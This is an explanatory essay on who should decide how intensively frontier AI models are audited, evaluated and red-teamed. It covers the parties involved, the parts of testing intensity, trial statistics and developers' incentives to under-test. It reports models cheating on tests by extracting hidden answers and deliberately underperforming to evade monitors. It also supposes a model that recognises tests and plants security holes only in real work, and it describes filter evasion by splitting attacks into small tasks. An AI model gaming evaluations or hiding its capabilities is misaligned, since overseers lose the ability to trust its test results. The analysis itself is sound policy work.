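# Who should set audit and red-teaming intensity for frontier AI models

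## What audits, evaluations and red-teaming of frontier models are

A frontier AI model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the most capable level of its time. The companies that build these models test them before and after release to find out whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network, whether it deceives the people it works for, and whether its safeguards work. The testing includes evaluations (structured tests), red-teaming (attacks on the model by people or programs looking for its failures) and audits (examinations of what a company has claimed or done, ending in a reported judgement).

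Somebody also has to decide how demanding the testing is: how many tests, over how many days, with what access to the model and against what pass mark. So far, developers have mostly decided this themselves. Kumari reports in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* that much of the testing still happens inside the companies. A statute, a public body or an independent auditor could set the requirements instead.

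The choice became pressing in 2026. Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* recounts that AI agents, which are models that use software tools to carry out tasks on their own, attacked business and government websites while their developers were testing how well they could hack. The heads of the leading companies then promised to let independent outsiders evaluate their models. Six companies repeated the promise in a document they signed at the White House in September, but a promise to allow outside evaluation does not settle how intensively the evaluators may test.

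### The terms

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) counts a model as frontier if its performance on a broad set of standard tests is no more than a year behind the best. A model can therefore drop out of the category without being changed, as better models are released. The paper defines the frontier by ability rather than computing power or money spent because ability bears more directly on risk.

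An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, what it tends to do, or what it can be stopped from doing. Results can differ across the three. For example, a model may be able to write working attack code and show no inclination to use it, yet still give it to any customer who asks. A passing result is limited evidence of safety, because the model may be capable of worse behaviour than testers found.

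In red-teaming, people or programs act as adversaries to find a model's failures. They try misleading instructions, role-play and repeated questioning to get past its safeguards. Bogen, in *Making Sense of the AI Auditing Ecosystem*, points out that people use the word for two different activities. Some mean a broad exploration to discover risks that nobody had thought of, while others mean an investigation of one known line of attack. A developer could do either to satisfy a requirement to "red-team" that doesn't specify which.

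An audit examines a developer's claims, controls or models against a stated standard and ends in a reported judgement. Unlike an evaluation, which can end with a number, an audit has to conclude whether the standard was met. It may involve no new test of the model. In November 2026, for instance, the research organisation Transluce agreed to spend six weeks reviewing the scope and quality of OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar behaviour, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. This review is closer to an audit than to an evaluation because it examines the company's testing.

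Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024), in *Public vs Private Bodies*, use "audit" more broadly, to include exploratory evaluations and monitoring. Bogen avoids the dispute over terms by sorting the activities according to how specific they are and how independent the people doing them are. She gives the example of a New York City law under which outside auditors measure a set bias metric in automated hiring tools, an exercise that is specific and fairly independent. The results are easy to compare between companies, but the method is poor at finding kinds of discrimination that the metric does not cover. A developer's in-house red-teaming before release, by contrast, has wide scope and little independence.

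### One release, from training to deployment

Osier 5 is an invented model from an invented company, Osier. While the model trains, Osier's engineers save regular snapshots of it and run the same automated evaluations on each: 300 virology questions and 40 hacking exercises. The company has a safety framework, which is a developer's published plan for testing its models and acting on dangerous results. Under one rule in the framework, Osier must add safeguards before releasing a model that solves half of the hacking exercises.

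The last snapshot solves 14 of the 40 exercises. A researcher then repeats the test with better software tools, ten attempts at each exercise, and a version of the model that Osier has not trained to refuse dangerous requests. The model solves 23, so the first test understated its underlying ability. The researcher's extra work to bring out the model's full abilities is called elicitation.

So Osier adds safeguards, training the model to refuse hacking requests and putting a filter in front of it. A dozen contractors then spend two weeks trying to get past both. One succeeds by splitting an attack into small coding tasks, none suspicious on its own, and spreading them over several accounts. Osier's 40 exercises contained nothing like this, which is a reason to red-team a model as well as evaluate it.

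An outside evaluator also gets ten days of access to the model and reports no serious hacking ability. In the week before launch, an auditing firm arrives. Its staff read logs, interview employees and compare Osier's actions with the commitments in its framework, but they don't prompt the model themselves. The evaluations ran on schedule, the filter was on and the right executive signed the form, so the firm reports that Osier complied. This is a compliance audit, which checks whether a developer did what a law or its own framework requires. Its verdict can be correct even if half of 40 exercises was a poor choice of threshold.

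Six weeks after Osier 5 goes on sale, the company lets it browse the web and gives it more computing time for each answer, so the earlier scores are for a version that nobody uses anymore. Real systems change in the same way. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate audit conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, and they want findings to expire once the assumptions behind them no longer hold.

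### The parties

The developers are companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. They own the models, run most of the tests and control what outsiders can see.

There is also a small group of specialist evaluators. METR, a non-profit, is best known for measuring how long a task AI agents can complete on their own. Apollo Research looks for scheming, meaning a model's covert pursuit of aims its developer did not intend. In January, Apollo Research (2026) announced that it was becoming a public benefit corporation, a company with a public purpose written into its charter, though people often call it a non-profit. It also said it was setting up a team to build products for monitoring AI agents. SecureBio, a non-profit, tests what models know about biology.

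Governments have their own testers. According to Brundage and colleagues, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had over 100 technical staff and £66 million a year at the start of 2026, and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had far less. Both have tested OpenAI's and Anthropic's models before release, and the developers fixed some of the safety problems the testers found. The EU AI Office, by contrast, is the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act.

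Commercial auditors are the largest group by headcount and the newest to checking frontier models for dangerous abilities. They have long certified companies' ordinary information security, and several AI developers hold such certificates. Brundage and colleagues estimate that non-profits and government institutes together have only a few hundred people who specialise in checking frontier models.

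### Six decisions

Stein and colleagues split an audit into three steps: developing the method and rules, collecting the evidence, and judging it. They leave out what happens afterwards, and they treat the selection and payment of the auditor as features of different types of auditor. To understand who controls testing intensity (how demanding a test or audit is), it helps to consider each of these separately.

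1. **Who sets the standard?** Osier did, when it wrote "half of the exercises" into its framework. A legislature, an agency or a standards body could have done it instead. An auditor can check a company against its own policies, against the law or against industry practice, and the choice matters a great deal. If a company claims only that it thought about safety before launch, confirming the claim is worth very little.
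2. **Who chooses the tester?** Osier again. The list of past assessments that accompanies METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* marks most of them as partnerships with the developer, but those of the Chinese models DeepSeek and Qwen as having no company involvement. Their developers had published the model files, so METR could go ahead without asking. A developer that keeps its files private can refuse any test that needs more than the public product.
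3. **Who pays?** It could be the developer, a government, a charity or a common fund. Payment need not be cash. METR takes no fee for this work but accepts free access and usage, and it has itself disclosed that these are a reason to stay on cordial terms with the companies, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026).
4. **Who runs the test?** This is the part that outsiders see, and the part that press releases mention.
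5. **Who judges the result?** The same test runs can support very different conclusions. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the model often cheated, for example by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR was estimating the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes half the time. With cheating counted as failure the estimate was about 11 hours. With cheating counted as success it was more than 270, and with the suspect runs thrown out it was 71. METR considered none of the three robust. Whoever picks the counting rule has picked the headline.
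6. **Who acts on it?** At Osier, the executives who want to launch. An evaluator can publish bad news, if its contract allows, but it cannot stop a release. Bogen describes assessments that found a real problem, after which the company called it interesting and moved forward anyway. She wants the consequences of each possible finding fixed in advance.

The outside evaluator at Osier shows why it matters to distinguish these. Suppose it had asked for a month, the version of the model without refusal training, and permission to test biology as well as hacking. Osier offered ten days, the version with refusals, and hacking only, and the evaluator accepted. It wrote every test itself, ran them without interference, judged the results honestly and published them. Osier's launch document truthfully says that independent experts tested the model for hacking ability. But a model that refuses hacking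 requests will score badly on hacking exercises, so the evaluator mostly measured the refusals, and it learned nothing about biology. The developer still decided how hard the test was, even though an outsider ran and judged it.

In practice, a developer can limit both an evaluator's time and what it publishes. NPR reports that OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio five business days with its Astra model before release. SecureBio narrowed its assessment to fit, then got only four days. Under a standard that several evaluators have adopted, 20 or more are often necessary. METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol needed approval from OpenAI's communications and legal teams before publication. METR understood the review to be about confidential material and changed no conclusions because of it. But it told readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight", because OpenAI had the legal right to block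 conclusions based on non-public information.

Developers sometimes set broader terms. OpenAI describes its outside testing as open-ended work in which the teams apply their own methods. For GPT-5.6 Sol, it gave METR a version of the model without guardrails and access to its raw written reasoning, much more than the Osier evaluator got. But this access depended on OpenAI's consent, and a less willing developer could have offered less.

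### The main arrangements

Four ways of dividing up these decisions dominate the debate:

- **The developer decides.** It writes its own framework, picks the tests and the testers, and acts on the results as it sees fit.
- **The developer decides, and a law holds it to its word.** The company still writes the framework, but a statute makes it publish the document and penalises it for departing from it.
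- **Licensed auditors apply a public standard.** A government credentials private auditors, which a California law of 2026 calls independent verification organizations (IVOs), and they check developers against criteria that the developers did not write.
- **A public body sets or runs the tests.** An agency specifies what testing a model must undergo, or its own staff do the testing.

Intensity is developer-chosen when the developer decides it, even if a law makes the developer's promises binding. It is externally set when a public body sets the tests. Audits by licensed auditors could fall into either category. If the public standard specifies which tests to run and what counts as passing, the developer no longer controls the intensity. If the standard only requires a company to follow its own framework, even a fully independent licensed auditor ends up enforcing the level of testing the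 company chose.

Other industries commonly mix public and private auditing. Stein and colleagues compared nine auditing regimes, most of them American. In aviation, public bodies are heavily involved in developing the audit, collecting the evidence and judging it. For the security of radio-frequency devices, private auditors collect and judge the evidence, and the public body judges only the auditors. Governments tended to be more involved where the potential harm was large and uncertain, the information sensitive and the checking expensive. Stein and colleagues did not measure which regimes work better. For advanced AI, they recommend that public bodies be directly involved in the most sensitive tests of the models themselves, and that private firms under public oversight handle most audits of company governance and security.

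## What testing intensity consists of and how it is measured

Whoever sets the intensity of testing has eight choices to make: which risks to cover, what access to give the testers, how much elicitation to do, how many expert hours and how much computing power to use, how many trials to run, how often to repeat the testing, how long to allow before release, and what counts as a pass. A law or contract can set a strict requirement for one of these and leave the rest unspecified.

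### The parts of intensity

Scope means which risks and which models are tested. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to look at four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by the AI, theft of models or data, and social harms such as addiction to chatbots. A company also keeps many models at once, including internal research models, previews for partners and versions tuned for one customer. An auditor who assesses the flagship product correctly can still miss a riskier model elsewhere in the company.

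The most basic level of access is the public product, which shows what a customer can get from the model today. A version without refusal training or filters shows what someone could get if those safeguards failed. Some testers also read the model's raw written reasoning or examine its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Internal records, such as training logs and incident reports, let a tester check whether the company ran its own tests as described.

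Elicitation raised the invented Osier 5's score from 14 exercises to 23, and more computing power can have a similar effect on real models. Standard evaluations limit how much computing power an agent may use on a task. AISI found in 2026 that raising this limit changed the measured capability, the difficulty of the tasks that agents could solve, and how fast frontier models appeared to improve. A tester with little computing power may therefore underestimate both a model's capability and the rate of progress.

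The number of trials matters most when a model succeeds only sometimes. AISI has a 32-step simulated network attack, which it estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed it in 2 of 10 attempts, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. If the true success rate is one in five, a tester will miss the ability 80% of the time with one attempt, 33% with five and 11% with ten. Even ten attempts leave the rate very uncertain, because 2 successes are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 3% to 56%.

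How often a test should be repeated depends on how quickly its findings become outdated. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, compare annual, quarterly and continuous audits, and short-notice reviews. They judge that findings about a model's behaviour become outdated fastest, because new versions and new ways around safeguards keep appearing, and that findings about company governance last longest. They also estimate that major models are released roughly 110 days apart, which means about three releases between annual audits. Brundage and colleagues propose reviewing governance once or twice a year, re-examining models after a new release or a serious incident, and using automated monitoring for the fastest changes.

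The time allowed before release limits what anyone can do about a bad result. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies AI capabilities, told NPR that outside evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice. If a team finds a serious problem on day nine, the developer has little time to fix it and the team has almost no time to test the fix.

Finally, somebody has to choose the pass mark. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* found that OpenAI's model refused 66% of high-risk biology prompts, while the best-performing models refuse over 90%. The model would pass if the mark were 60% but fail if it were 90%. A mark for refusals also has to be paired with one for correct responses to safe prompts, since a model that refused everything would score 100% on refusals. SecureBio reports that GPT-5.6 Sol responded correctly to 99% of the safe prompts.

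### Two tests of 400 hours

Suppose Osier gives each of two teams 400 hours with its model. The first team has ten people, who spend 40 hours each testing the public version for ten different risks. The second has five people, who spend two weeks only on hacking. This team gets the version without refusal training and as much computing power as it asks for.

Osier 5 has three problems. With its refusals removed, it can break into a well-defended network. It tells some distressed users to stop taking their medication. And Osier's engineers use an unfiltered internal version that has far more access to the company's servers than it needs.

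The first team finds the bad medical advice and the second finds the hacking ability. Osier could truthfully report 800 hours of expert testing, but neither team finds the internal version because nobody told them it existed. Another 400 hours of prompting wouldn't have revealed it, but someone with the company's computing records could have found it in an afternoon.

### What a clean run of trials can establish

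Suppose a model fails at a fixed rate *p* and the trials are independent, meaning that the result of one does not affect the chances in the next. The probability of *n* trials without a failure is then (1 − *p*)^*n*. To get a 95% upper bound on the failure rate, testers look for the value of *p* that makes a clean run just 5% likely:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. If the failure rate were above the bound, a run of that length with no failures would happen less than 5% of the time.

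| Trials without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures this allows in a million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | about 1% | 10,000 |
| 1,000 | about 0.3% | 3,000 |
| 30,000 | about 0.01%, or 1 in 10,000 | 100 |
| 3,000,000 | about 1 in a million | 1 |

The bound is the highest failure rate that the tests cannot rule out, not an estimate of how often the model fails. A model with 1,000 clean trials may never fail, but its testers cannot rule out as many as 3,000 failures in a million uses. Whether this is acceptable depends on how much harm each failure does, since 3,000 working attack programs would be far more serious than 3,000 rude replies.

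One failure in 1,000 trials raises the bound to about 4.7 in 1,000. If the developer then fixes the fault, the 999 good results can't be counted as a clean record for the repaired model, because they came from the old version. To get back to 3 in 1,000, the developer needs 1,000 new trials of the repaired model with no failures.

### When the trials are not independent

The formula assumes that each trial is an independent sample of the conditions in which the model will be used, and testing often violates this assumption. The mildest violation is repetition. If Osier makes ten attempts at each of its 40 exercises and sees no failure, it has 400 clean trials and an apparent bound of 0.75%. But if attempts at the same exercise always turn out the same way, Osier has only 40 independent trials and the bound is about 7.5%. The correct bound will usually lie between the two.

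Attackers are a bigger problem because they choose their inputs. Suppose one prompt in a million gets past a model's safeguards. A thousand prompts drawn at random have about a 0.1% chance of including one that works. But an attacker changes his approach after each refusal, keeps whatever brought him closer, and can reuse a successful prompt as often as he likes. A low failure rate among ordinary users is therefore weak evidence that the model will resist an attacker, which is why red-teamers often report how long they took to find a failure.

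The formula fails altogether if a model can recognise a test. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical company that gives a coding assistant 1,000 tests before customers use it 10,000 times. The company initially thinks it equally likely that the assistant is trustworthy or that it would put security holes in customers' code. If an untrustworthy assistant did this at random in 1% of tasks, its chance of passing every test would be 0.99^1000, or less than 1 in 20,000, so a clean record would make the company almost certain that the assistant was trustworthy.

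If the rate were 1 in 10,000 instead of 1%, the untrustworthy assistant would pass all 1,000 tests about 90% of the time, and the company would learn almost nothing. An untrustworthy assistant that could tell tests from real work could write secure code in every test and put security holes only in code for customers. Both kinds of assistant would then be certain to pass, so the odds would stay at 50:50 however many tests of this kind the company ran. Clean tests would become informative again if the assistant could not tell tests from real work, because it would then have to behave the same way in both.

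Some evidence suggests that current models can tell when they are being tested. METR observed GPT-5.6 Sol reasoning about the evaluation environment. In April 2026, AISI reported that an agent in an isolated test environment worked out the institute's name and a human operator's identity, despite initial countermeasures. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra*, the model could deliberately underperform in evaluations without being detected. OpenAI had pushed it to evade the monitors, so the result is not evidence that it would do so without that pressure. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies the risk of losing control of AI, told NPR there is "pretty strong evidence" that current AIs do not game their tasks for very long-term goals. If he is right, clean test results are still somewhat informative today, though nobody can say how far to discount them.

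### Effort in recent tests

Published figures on effort are patchy. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5 (the report that accompanies a model's release) describes targeted red-teaming in hacking and biology and feedback from nearly 200 early-access partners. The number of partners indicates how widely people tried the model, but not how hard any of them tried to make it fail.

Outside evaluators are often more specific about time. SecureBio had two pre-release versions of GPT-5.5 for six weekdays, from 2 to 9 April 2026, with OpenAI's filter for biological content switched off. That was two weekdays more than it later got with Astra, but still far short of the 20 that are often necessary. A single figure for "days of external testing" would leave out how good SecureBio's access was.

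AISI has measured how long its experts need to find a universal jailbreak, a general way of getting round a model's safety rules. The time rose from minutes to several hours between model generations, according to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. This is based on AISI's comparison of two models released six months apart, which found a 40-fold increase for biological misuse. The improvement holds for certain models and kinds of harmful request, and AISI found vulnerabilities in every system it tested.

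This difference would make results from a fixed testing budget misleading. If the older model took ten minutes to break, the newer one would take nearly seven hours. Testers with an hour for each model would break only the older one, and a reader could conclude that the newer one was secure. With two days, the same testers would break both. A red-teaming result of no failures therefore means little unless the testers also report how long they tried and how skilled they were.

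Testers' effort can also go into a version that never reaches customers. AISI's experts found a universal jailbreak in GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious hacking query OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but a configuration problem kept AISI from verifying the final version, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*.

### The scoring rule

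METR's three estimates of how long a task GPT-5.6 Sol can manage all come from the same runs. They differ only in how METR scored cheating, a decision that takes no testing time.

| How METR treated cheating | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Runs with cheating discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | over 270 hours | none stated; beyond the suite's reliable range |

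Suppose a law required extra safeguards for any model with an estimate above 40 hours. GPT-5.6 Sol would be exempt under METR's standard method but would need the safeguards under either of the other methods. More expert time would not resolve the disagreement, because it is about what to count.

Each method can be defended. A customer who wants to know how much honest work the model can do should count cheating as failure. Someone worried about a model that breaks rules might argue that finding and extracting a hidden answer is a dangerous skill, and that scoring it as zero hides what the tester most needs to know. Discarding the runs, an apparent compromise, left METR with no data for several of the most informative long tasks. Only 5 of the suite's 228 tasks are designed to take 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before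 it*.

METR still judged that the model's software and research abilities were not far beyond those of its rivals, and that the model did not meet OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement. But it relied on other test scores, which OpenAI had shared, and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. AISI also found cheating in all of its own evaluations of hacking ability, so the problem is not limited to METR's tasks.

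### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose combining most of these parts into four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how confident an auditor can be in a conclusion about a company. Each level includes the access given at lower levels. The costs are loose estimates, and the dates are what Brundage and colleagues considered possible as of January 2026, given enough investment.

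| Level | Time and access | What auditors can find | What they can miss | Cost | Feasible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; several versions of one system through an interface, with filters on or off; some internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps between policy and documents | Abilities that need sophisticated elicitation; undisclosed models; any deliberate concealment | $300,000–600,000 | Already |
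| AAL-2, moderate | Months or more; partial access to the insides of key systems; samples of logs; staff interviews | Negligence; favourable results picked from a larger set; gaps between policy and practice | Problems outside the samples; hidden training runs; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; full access to all models; the right to examine anything | Most concealment; major undisclosed training runs | Collusion between several parties; tampered monitoring or hardware | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
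| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several separate audit teams; tamper-evident logs; unannounced inspections | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Evasion methods that no verification expert has thought of | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. In January 2026, they thought AAL-3 would be very difficult at best and AAL-4 was infeasible. They include AAL-4 partly because governments might one day need it to verify compliance with an agreement between the United States and China.

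AAL-1 is a low standard because its auditors take most of what the company tells them on trust, but some recent tests still don't meet it. SecureBio had eight calendar days with GPT-5.5, while an AAL-1 audit typically takes a few weeks. It did have the access that AAL-1 calls for, with the filter switched off. An auditor at AAL-2 would also rerun some of the company's own evaluations and check that the audited model is the one customers use.

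The levels mainly rank how hard it would be for a company to mislead its auditors, by mistake or on purpose, not how often a model fails. Even if an AAL-4 auditor established beyond reasonable doubt that a company ran 300 trials without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate would still be about 1%.

### What a rule can fix in numbers

A legislature can write some parts of testing intensity into law, for example by requiring 20 business days of access, a version of the model without safeguards, and a new test after every major release. Outsiders can check whether a company complied, and the company cannot easily dispute what they find.

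Numbers for trials and computing power are harder to fix in advance. Testing under a cap that seemed generous last year may understate what this year's model can do. A rule could instead set the required precision and let that determine the number of trials. AISI has published a tool that keeps running an evaluation where uncertainty is high and stops where the estimate is precise or stable enough. For rare failures, the formula above gives the number of trials needed. A regulator that wants assurance that the failure rate is below 1 in 10,000 needs about 30,000 trials without a failure, whatever the model. Someone still has to judge whether the prompts differ enough to count as separate trials and whether they resemble what the model will meet in use.

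Even the pass mark, which looks like the most numerical part of testing intensity, depends on judgement, because METR's readings show that "40 hours" means little until somebody has decided what counts as success. Scope and elicitation depend on judgement even more. Testers cannot use a number to identify risks nobody has thought of yet, or to determine when a skilled team has tried hard enough. AISI reports that INESIA, the French institute for AI evaluation, advises evaluators who are short of time, computing power and expertise to begin with the decision that the result will inform. Brundage and colleagues would standardise the audit process but let auditors choose their own methods and measures, and widen the scope if they found something worrying.

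A rule can still require the people who make this judgement to explain their reasons. SecureBio publishes which versions of a model it had access to and for how long, and if that access was insufficient, it states how this probably affected its view of the risk. It also keeps some tasks entirely private and compares a model's scores on the private and shared tasks, which helps to reveal whether the developer trained for the test. A law could require every evaluator to do both without specifying any tasks.

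## Why a developer may test less than the public would want

A developer that decides how hard to test its own model pays for the testing and loses sales while it waits, but if it misses a serious flaw, much of the damage may fall on people who never bought the model. The argument that developers will under-test, or test less than would be best if harm to everyone were counted, has two more premises: rivals take business from a company that delays, and a bad result obliges the developer to disclose the flaw, fix it or postpone the launch, which may give it a reason not to look very hard.

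A developer may test less than the public would want even if nobody at the company is careless or dishonest. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) argued that self-regulation was unlikely to protect the public sufficiently. Its contributors included people who worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, though not all contributors endorsed every claim.

### A worked illustration

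All the numbers in this illustration are invented. Suppose that Osier, with no testing at all, has a 20% chance of releasing a model with a serious flaw. After *x* million dollars of testing, the chance that it misses the flaw is

0.2 · exp(−*x*/10)

so each further million removes about a tenth of the chance that remains. A missed flaw does $10 billion of harm. Osier bears $500 million of this through lawsuits, repairs and lost customers.

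Osier gains from more testing as long as spending another $1 million on it cuts Osier's expected loss by more than $1 million. When the remaining chance is *p*, the next $1 million cuts that loss by *p*/10 × $500 million, which falls to $1 million when *p* is 2%. Osier reaches that point after spending about $23 million. Someone who counted the full $10 billion would continue until *p* was 0.1%, which takes about $53 million. If each $1 million of testing also costs Osier $1 million in business lost through delay, Osier stops when *p* is 4%, after spending about $16 million.

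| What the decision-maker counts | Spending on testing | Chance of missing the flaw | Expected harm to everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Osier's own losses | $23 million | 2% | $200 million |
| Osier's own losses, with delay doubling the cost | $16 million | 4% | $400 million |
| All the harm | $53 million | 0.1% | $10 million |

Going from $23 million to $53 million would cost Osier $30 million and reduce its own expected losses by only $9.5 million, but it would reduce everyone's expected losses by $190 million.

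The result depends mainly on the share of harm that Osier bears. It bears a twentieth, so it accepts a risk 20 times as high as the best level. The initial risk of 20% hardly matters. If it were 40%, both decision-makers would spend $7 million more and stop at the same risks. The cost of testing matters more. If $2 million of testing reduced risk as much as $10 million does now, Osier would stop at 0.4% instead of 2%.

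The formula also assumes that a missed flaw always causes harm, that Osier fixes whatever it finds, and that more testing keeps finding more flaws. If the model can recognise tests, the last assumption fails, and the extra $30 million of testing might find nothing more. No real developer knows its own curve, so an actual testing budget is partly a guess.

### How much of the harm the developer bears

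Damage to a developer's reputation is a good reason to doubt the figure of one twentieth. OpenAI was raising money in November 2026 at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). If a disaster cut that valuation by 0.8%, shareholders would lose $10 billion, as much as the entire harm in the illustration. A company that expected such a loss would have reason to spend the full $53 million voluntarily.

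But customers and investors can punish a company only for harm they can trace to it. If they traced one flaw in twenty, the expected loss would be back at $500 million. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes this as a market failure, in which companies have less incentive to invest in safety when harm is diffuse, delayed or hard to trace to its source. One of its examples is non-consensual intimate imagery, where the victim suffers psychological and social harm that is not counted in the cost of developing the AI system. Reputation therefore gives a developer more reason to look for failures the public would link to it, such as a chatbot giving deadly advice, than for ways its model contributes slightly to thousands of frauds.

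Courts could make developers pay for harm to strangers. Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm its product causes however careful it was, which would in principle make Osier liable for the whole $10 billion. Under negligence, it pays only if it took less care than the law required. Neither rule works well if victims can't show which model was involved, or if the damage exceeds what the company owns. An insurer may insist on more testing before it sells a policy. But a liability policy covers only what the developer would owe, so it doesn't compensate victims for harm the developer isn't legally liable for.

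An AI provider can gain from making its model safer even when it isn't liable for accidents, because accidents also hurt its customers. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one provider selling to several competing firms. For example, a travel agency's reputation suffers if its chatbot gives a customer unqualified legal advice about cancelling a booking, so the agency will pay more for a safer model. Competition generally pushes these firms to invest more in safety than would maximise their industry's profits. The provider may still invest too little, because it has to bargain over its fee and captures only part of the value it creates.

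This is a real incentive to test, even without a regulator. But Tsoy's model covers lower-impact errors and explicitly excludes catastrophic risks. The incentive also depends on losses to the customer. A travel agency has a direct interest in whether an AI model gives travellers bad legal advice, but hardly any in whether it helps a stranger attack a hospital.

Investors could push a developer to test more or less. A fund with shares in several AI companies and in the wider economy has more to lose from a disaster than any one developer, but it may also want its AI companies to grow quickly. Staff who care about safety can refuse to approve a test, speak to journalists or leave. Jan Leike, OpenAI's former head of alignment, left after disagreeing with its leaders over safety strategy (Windows Central, *OpenAI is reportedly prioritizing shiny products over safety processes again*). His departure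 embarrassed the company but also removed an insider who would have argued for more testing.

### How much rivals punish delay

The delay caused by testing probably deters developers more than the expense. Brundage and colleagues put even their most demanding audits at several million dollars a year, which is very little for a company worth over a trillion. But a rival may release its own model while the developer is still testing. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists lost market share as a risk of delaying a release for additional testing.

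The public does not share all of this loss. If a customer buys from a rival instead of waiting for Osier, Osier loses the sale but the customer still gets a model. If the delay deprives people of something useful, the public does lose, and the best amount of testing falls. In the illustration, if delay doubled the cost of testing for everyone, the best level would be about $46 million instead of $53 million, still far above Osier's $16 million.

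Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tries to separate the effect of the race from the effect of harm to others. In the paper's model, three companies each choose how much of their computing power to put into making AI more capable. The first to arrive has the best chance of a commercial prize, but a catastrophe caused by any of them ruins all three. Racing companies take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists, compared with 69 months under a common rule.

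Gan finds that the contest to arrive first matters more than the shared danger. When the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 75%, removing the contest before the shared danger closes over 90% of the gap in risk between racing and a common rule. The contest accounts for less of the gap if the shared danger is removed first, and for 65% on average across the two orders. If this is right, making each company pay for the harm it causes would not be enough, because each would still gain by arriving first. Gan also finds that one company's restraint achieves much less than a common rule, since its rivals slow down only partly.

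These results depend heavily on the assumptions. Gan sets the strength of the contest so that racing companies put half their computing power into research, so the racing speed is an assumption rather than a result. The 75% comes from another group's scenario and is not an estimate. The model counts only losses to the companies, so with three companies, each bears about a third of the losses counted. In the Osier illustration the developer bears a twentieth, so harm to others matters much more there. Gan's model also holds safety effort fixed, so it supports a conclusion about speed more directly than one about hours of testing.

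Rivals may not punish delay at all if they are afraid of the same disaster. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, study two firms that can each speed up, slow down or pause while safety research advances at a steady rate. If the firms' capabilities get too far ahead of safety, both risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. The outcome depends on how large this risk is:

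- When the risk is low, the firms race.
- When it is intermediate, they may race or hold back, depending on what each expects of the other.
- When it is high, racing is no longer a stable outcome in the main version of the model, and each firm has reason to hold back without any regulator.

This is a serious objection to the premise that a developer can't risk waiting, but it applies best to a catastrophe that would also ruin the developers. A flaw that harms only strangers poses no such risk to the firms, so the argument that they will test too little still holds. Fudenberg and Koh also find that restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide new capabilities for a time, because a firm can build up a lead before its rival responds. This condition is realistic, since AI developers use unreleased models internally.

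### When it pays not to know

A duty to disclose test results can make a company test less. Farrell in 1986 and Shavell in 1994 observed that firms have more incentive to acquire information when they don't have to disclose it. Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, worked out the consequences for a company that can pay to learn how dangerous its product is. The buyers bear the harm, so they pay less for a product they believe is dangerous.

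Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a product earns $64 million if buyers know it is safe, $16 million if they know it is dangerous and $36 million if nobody knows. It is equally likely to be safe or dangerous. If the company must disclose what it finds, it earns an average of $40 million with a test and $36 million without one, so it will pay at most $4 million for the test.

Without the duty to disclose, a company with a bad result keeps quiet. Buyers can't tell it from a company that never tested, so they become a little suspicious of every silent company, and each such company earns, say, $28 million. A company that tests earns $64 million if the news is good and $28 million if it is bad. The average is $46 million, which is $18 million more than it would earn without testing. If the test costs $10 million, the company will run it only if it is allowed to hide a bad result.

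Polinsky and Shavell conclude that either mandatory or voluntary disclosure can be better for society overall, so they do not argue that companies should be free to hide bad results. Companies find out more when disclosure is voluntary, but mandatory disclosure gives buyers better information about whatever the company has found.

The conflict disappears under strict liability. The company compensates buyers for any harm, so they don't need to know the risk, and a duty to disclose no longer affects how much the company tests. The company still gains from knowing the risk because it can set its price accordingly, though it may test too little or too much. Under negligence the problem returns, because a company that takes the required care owes buyers nothing. *Products Liability, Signaling and Disclosure* likewise finds that the choice between mandatory disclosure and liability depends on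 whether the firm faces substantial liability for a consumer's harm.

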